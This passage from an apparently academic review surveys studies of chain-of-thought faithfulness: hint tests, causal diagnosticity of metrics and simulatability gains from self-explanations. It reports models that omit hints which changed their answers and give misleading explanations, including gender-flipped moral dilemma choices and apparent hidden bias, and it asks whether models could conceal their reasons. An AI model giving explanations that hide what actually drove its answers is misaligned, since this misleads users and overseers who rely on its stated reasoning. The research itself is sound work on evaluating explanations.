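Some of the disagreement arises because the tests look for different faults. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. At least 80% of the chains of thought they tested in three small models failed the test. Replacing the failed chains with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the models had been relying on at least some of the reasoning in those chains even though it left out the hint.

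They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it close to 90% of the time. For hints in the prompt's metadata or in visual marks beside an option, sampling more chains made little difference.

Omitting the hint is a serious fault because the hint changed the answer, even though an incomplete explanation is not necessarily an unfaithful one. Users also normally see one chain of thought, not 16. The test with dots shows only that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues call this dependence causal faithfulness, and distinguish it from whether the text gives useful information about what led to the answer.

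The hint test also requires a person or program to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic classifiers and concluded that a single figure, such as the reported 39% rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints, is not an objective property of the model.

### Testing the tests

To find out which tests work, researchers need explanations they already know to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by editing what models know. A model taught that Rihanna is a researcher should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", and so should a copy taught that she is a lawyer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a true explanation of the first model's answer but a false explanation of the copy's.

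The researchers gave each metric a true and a false explanation of the same model's answer and recorded how often the metric scored the true one higher. They call this rate causal diagnosticity. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using factual questions, analogies, object counting and questions that need several steps of reasoning. No metric scored significantly above the 0.50 baseline on every task with both models. The rewording test came closest. Its eight scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, and five were significantly above the baseline. Other metrics varied widely. For example, replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma on factual questions.

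The counterfactual test scored 0.000 every time. A metric based on simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers, never scored above 0.08. These scores are much worse than guessing largely because the study gives credit only when the true explanation scores strictly higher than the other one, so ties count as failures. Both metrics are coarse and often give the two explanations the same score. A metric that tied on every pair would score 0 under this formula, but 0.50 if each tie earned half a point.

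This effect can be large. In the researchers' own comparison on factual questions with Qwen, the test with dots scored 0.008 when it only classified explanations as faithful or unfaithful, and 0.82 when it measured how far the answer's probability had moved. The counterfactual test was probably also handicapped because the explanations in the main experiments were written in advance, and such explanations will hardly ever contain a randomly inserted word.

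Some of the edits also failed. If an edit works, the model should predict the text of the true explanation better than that of the false one. It did for nearly all the factual questions, but for fewer than half of the analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The supposedly true explanations of the analogies may therefore have been false, so CC-SHAP's scores for chains of thought on that task (0.94 with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen) are weak evidence of how well the measure works. But failed edits can't explain the poor results on factual questions.

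The main experiments placed the new facts in the prompt and used explanations that the models had not written. They therefore tested whether the metrics can identify a true explanation, but not how well the metrics work on real self-explanations. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the metrics generally scored even lower.

The model assumption says that two models reason identically if they make the same predictions on all inputs, so two models that give the same answer to one question for different reasons don't refute it. Asked whether Rihanna is a lawyer, one edited model should say yes and the other no. The sorting programs are still a real counterexample, because their outputs never differ. The edited models are closer to the cases Siegel and colleagues have in mind, where a difference in reasoning is hidden on one question but shows up on another.

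In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to see whether the tests measure the same thing. If they do, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the others. Among Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training for one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. In 47 of 55 comparisons, training for Tutek and colleagues' test raised the score on a test that doesn't alter the model's parameters. The tests seem to have something in common, but a gain on one doesn't reliably predict a gain on another.

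Other researchers have tried to label real chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* uses expert annotators, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies, because people can't see the process they are judging. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses tasks designed so that the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. This gave labels for 3,066 chains of thought from ten models. Most metrics tested against these labels did little better than chance. The best ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its performance did not carry over to judging individual steps.

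The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that such labels are relative to the design of the tasks. The labels also depend on inferring the model's internal process from its outputs, and Siegel and colleagues make the same kind of inference. It is stronger with these tasks because they are meant to rule out other ways of reaching the output. But anyone who rejects all such inferences must also reject this evidence that the metrics fail.

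## Whether stated reasons help predict what the model does

If an explanation describes how a model decides, reading it should help people predict the model's other decisions. Simulatability tests are based on this idea. In the counterfactual version, an observer reads a model's answer to one question and the model's explanation for it, then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

In a simulatability test, the observer has to predict the model's answer, even if it is wrong. In the user studies that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against, by contrast, an explanation could help people with their own task without reflecting how the model worked. Simulatability also depends on an explanation's meaning, not only on its words. An explanation that contains the right words but reverses their roles could pass the counterfactual test, but it would lead an observer to the wrong prediction.

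### Precision and the missing baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to free-form explanations. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation was misleading. GPT-4 gave a similarly misleading explanation when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

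The researchers measured two properties of an explanation. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, counting only questions the explanation lets the reader answer. Generality is the variety of those questions, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it lets the reader answer a wider range of questions. More general explanations were neither more nor less precise.

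On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% precision. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (0.012), although plausibility raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise.

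The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the readers always had them and might have predicted many of the answers from common sense alone. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be when language models make the predictions. They asked models to predict a text classifier's output on texts chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

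### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deals with this by having each predictor answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the gain is 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

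The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets were tables of real or realistic records, which the models used to judge, for example, whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon leave. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For each record, the researchers chose a follow-up from the same table that differed in at most two features, which avoids impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to cancer records, they got a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. Five language models then made predictions for 7,000 pairs of questions.

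One reason for the new measure was that tests with planted cues, such as the hint test, work only if the cue changes the model's answer. The researchers argue that newer models increasingly ignore such cues, which leaves the tests little to measure. The worry is reasonable, but cues still worked on some models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that one set of cues changed 35% of the answers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to multiple-choice questions, and another set changed 16%.

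Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2 it was 35%, as accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. For example, the gain was 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ran these tests in January 2026, and newer models have superseded all the commercial ones.

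### When explanations mislead

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include every case in which all the predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they had been wrong before.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the four men crossing. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 made the same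 switch, after citing a "principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm to others".

The average gain was only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, the gain was negative for all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations. A moral principle may be especially misleading because it seems to apply to every similar case, whether or not the model follows it.

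The researchers found little sign that models were mainly hiding social bias. On income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. This is compatible with the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues. If race changes few decisions, explanations that never disclose its use will rarely mislead a predictor. Individual cases can still look like hidden bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, but that a divorced Black executive with otherwise identical details did not. Its explanation for the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status.

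### What the gain leaves out

Nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers vary from run to run. To measure this limit, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the gain that an ideal predictor would achieve by always choosing the model's most common answer. This would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

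The rest may have causes other than unfaithfulness. A true account of why a model judged one patient to be ill may not reveal how it would judge a patient with different symptoms, and a predictor can misapply a good explanation. A high gain also doesn't prove that the stated reasons are true, as the example of Claude's addition showed. A cruder simulatability metric also did badly in Zaman and Srivastava's comparison, though largely because of ties.

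The gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors predicted too many changes of answer. Qwen3-32B predicted a change for 39% of the answers that stayed the same, and Gemini 3 Flash for 17%. Explanations cut these rates to 20% and 12%. Across all the tested models, the normalized gain is about 34% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor but only 23% with Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting the predictors' bias, and perhaps any sensible defence of the original answer would correct it.

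### Do models know something about themselves?

To test this possibility, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. They limited the comparison to the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
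| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations helped more than substitutes written by other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. But the substitutes still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers and had no information about the model being predicted. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to that model.

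One example suggests why a model's own explanation may help predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been at the company for less than two years, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In a follow-up question, the employee instead had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read its own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

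The researchers attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. But the example has a simpler explanation. If GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign, that belief will influence both its predictions and what it writes about why employees leave. It could then describe its own decisions better than Sonnet could, even if it couldn't observe how it made them.

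Most of the models could also draw on reasoning they had written before responding. The researchers point out that the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had an advantage too. However, the order of the explanation and the answer varied at random across prompts. When the explanation came first, even a Gemma model could base its answer on the reasons it had just written.

The comparison therefore shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but not that the model obtained it by examining its internal processes. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that had learned how the first model behaves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. After training, each model predicted its own behavior about as well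 as the other model did, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite result on a different task. The researchers trained models to predict whether altering part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity would change its output, and Qwen3-8B itself made the most accurate predictions. Models may therefore have privileged access to their own computations for some kinds of question after special training. This is far from showing that an ordinary model uses information about its internal processes when a user asks for its reasons.

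### Human readers and other kinds of explanation

In all the earlier comparisons with and without explanations, the predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance over 700 questions. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence without improving predictions create the danger that Jacovi and Goldberg described with their judge. Some explanations led people to abandon correct predictions. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

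The same study found much larger gains when language models made the predictions, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are probably inflated, because the models could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model got only 40% right without explanations, which is worse than tossing a coin. The models agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to how much an explanation helps a human reader.

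*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with verbalized feature attributions. A program finds the attributions by altering parts of the input to see which ones affect the model's output, and a template turns the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

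Chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at prediction by 18 to 24 points, and naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17. Post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4 points, and naming single words made almost no difference. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users helped more than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

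The chains of thought may have helped so much on the passages partly because they contained facts relevant to the follow-up question. In one published example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

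### Beyond tables of records

The largest gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* come from yes-or-no judgments about short lists of features, which are unusually easy to explain. On written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

How much training helps depends heavily on the kind of question. Hase and Potts rewarded models for chains of thought that helped another model predict their answers. When questions contained planted cues, this training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points on a score that also penalizes false alarms. On ordinary related questions, predictions improved by only 2 points. The gains also did not carry over from cues that favor an answer to cues that argue against one.

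Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behavior on more varied prompts, including real users' requests. Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function "randomNum(max, min)", and misstated the range of numbers it returned in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The names had apparently misled it, and an explanation that said so would have let an observer predict the improvement. The researchers trained models to write such explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described changes that often didn't have the claimed effect. Models' failure to find the smallest edit that changes their answer suggests the same weakness.

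Even where the average gain is high, a user can't tell whether a particular explanation is misleading, though the model's stated confidence helps somewhat. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 for medium confidence and 3 for low. But the models in these tests had no obvious incentive to misreport how they judged a patient or an employee. The researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasons.
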